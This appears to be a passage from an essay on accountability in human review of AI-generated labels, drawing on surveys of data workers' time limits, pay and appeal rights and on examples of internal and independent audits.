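Another objection is that blame falls on whoever was closest to the mistake. When a label causes harm, the easiest person to find is the reviewer who clicked "accept". Records can make this worse if they include the reviewer's name but not the name of the manager who allowed two minutes per conversation, because people will then blame the wrong person. A fair log would therefore also include the time allowed and the name of whoever approved the model, the threshold and the guideline.

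Tahlia Kirk, a technical writer at Accenture who works on Google projects, describes a similar problem in *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a study by the union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity. Since the company introduced AI tools, Kirk says, writers seem to spend a quarter of their day answering the client's complaints about errors. The client wants them to prove that its own tool made the errors, so they have to search each text's version history. Even when the history shows that the tool was at fault, the writers have to correct its mistakes.

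### Time, information and authority

Both objections depend on whether reviewers can overrule the model in practice. AWU-CWA and TechEquity surveyed 160 data workers in the United States between April and July 2025 and interviewed 15 of them. Their jobs included rating search results, evaluating chatbot answers and labelling data.

About 69% had to meet an estimated time for each task, and more than half of these felt the time was often too short to do the task accurately. A worker at Telus, one of the contractors, described having five minutes to check whether a YouTube video broke the rules, even if the video lasted three hours. Anyone who took ten minutes was paid for five. At $14 an hour, a rate Telus workers reported, this cuts the real wage to $7. A worker therefore earns less per hour by checking such a video properly than by accepting its label quickly.

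Many of the workers also lacked information. Only 14% said the standards for staying in good standing were completely clear, and 46% were given tasks without proper training at least several times a week. Until late 2024, Google encouraged raters to skip specialised answers that they weren't qualified to judge. It then encouraged them to rate the parts they understood. A rating like this still looks like a human check, but it may not cover the part that was wrong.

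One worker at the contractor GlobalLogic said that raters were expected to be 97% accurate, despite having almost no training. The study gives no details of how the company measures accuracy, but the method matters. If the running example's operator scored auditors by their agreement with the model, an auditor who was always right would score 95.88% and miss the 97% target, while one who copied the model would score 100%.

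Authority is harder to measure. About 31% of the survey's respondents had been suspended, and 88% of those weren't paid while suspended. One, who suspected that an automated system had flagged the account, was suspended for three months with no formal way to appeal and got back in only because a manager intervened. Another, an expert in business, had an answer marked down by someone without that expertise. Instead of dealing properly with an appeal, managers sometimes advised workers to raise their average by doing more tasks.

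Yang (2026), in *An AI job boom?*, found similar problems in interviews with data workers in China and Australia. The workers often didn't know which company they were labelling for or whether a person or an AI system was assessing their work. They had minimal rights to appeal the assessment. Chinese platforms often pay only for work that passes, so a wrong assessment can leave a worker unpaid for hours of work. In Bovens's terms, these workers face consequences but have little chance to explain themselves.

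Yang had interviewed only ten people, and the research was still under way. The American survey recruited people through social media and workers' networks, which may have attracted those with complaints, so its percentages don't describe data workers in general. Most respondents weren't auditing model labels, and neither study measured how many wrong labels resulted. Still, the studies show that some people who are supposed to check AI systems work under conditions that discourage careful checking.

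A job title isn't good evidence of authority. According to the IAPP article *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, companies often cite an organisational chart as proof that they have assigned human oversight. This is one practitioner's view, but a chart can't show what happens when a reviewer disagrees with the model. Better evidence would be how often reviewers changed a label, how many of those changes were later reversed and by whom, how long reviewers had for each item, and whether anyone lost pay for disagreeing. Reviewers might change few labels because the model is good or because they are afraid to object, and planting errors among the labels can help show which.

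### Internal and independent audits

An organisation can audit its own labels or have an outsider do it. Internal auditors know the guideline and have access to the data and logs, but they answer to the managers whose work they check. Outside auditors can be more critical, but they often see only what the organisation shows them, and being paid by it can limit their independence.

The choice of sample is one place where independence matters. If an operator secretly ran five random audits of 1,000 conversations each and published only the best result, it would typically report an error rate of about 3.4% instead of 4.12%, without changing any labels. The operator can't do this if an outside organisation draws the sample and receives the results first. The auditors can still be the operator's own staff, as long as an outsider blindly relabels some of the same items.

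Independence doesn't give an auditor the power to change anything. Bovens notes that ombudsmen and many public audit offices can expose waste and recommend improvements but usually can't enforce them, so they depend on a parliament to put pressure on those in charge. A labelling audit needs similar backing, such as a contract that lets the buyer reject the data if its error rate exceeds a stated limit.

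Some evidence suggests that each kind of scrutiny can change outcomes, but only from individual cases. OpenAI withdrew its support for SWE-bench Verified, which it had created, after an internal audit. This shows that an internal audit can lead to an unwelcome conclusion if the company is willing to publish the result, although OpenAI also chose which items to audit.

The clearest case of outside pressure came from journalists rather than auditors. In February 2026, the Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet reported that Meta's glasses were recording intimate scenes. A Sama worker told Arends that Meta emptied the work queues that night and that managers began looking for whoever had talked to the press. Sama made redundancies in April, and workers say they were told the report was the reason. Neither company responded to Arends, so Meta's motives remain unconfirmed. If the workers' account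 is right, the consequences of outside scrutiny fell on the people who handled the data rather than those who designed the product.

These cases can't show which kind of audit works better. That would require comparing similar pipelines, some with internal audits and some with independent ones, and counting how often a bad audit result led the operator to correct labels, delay a release or compensate someone. Until someone does this, an operator can at least state in the contract which error rate will stop a release, who will measure it and who may make an exception.
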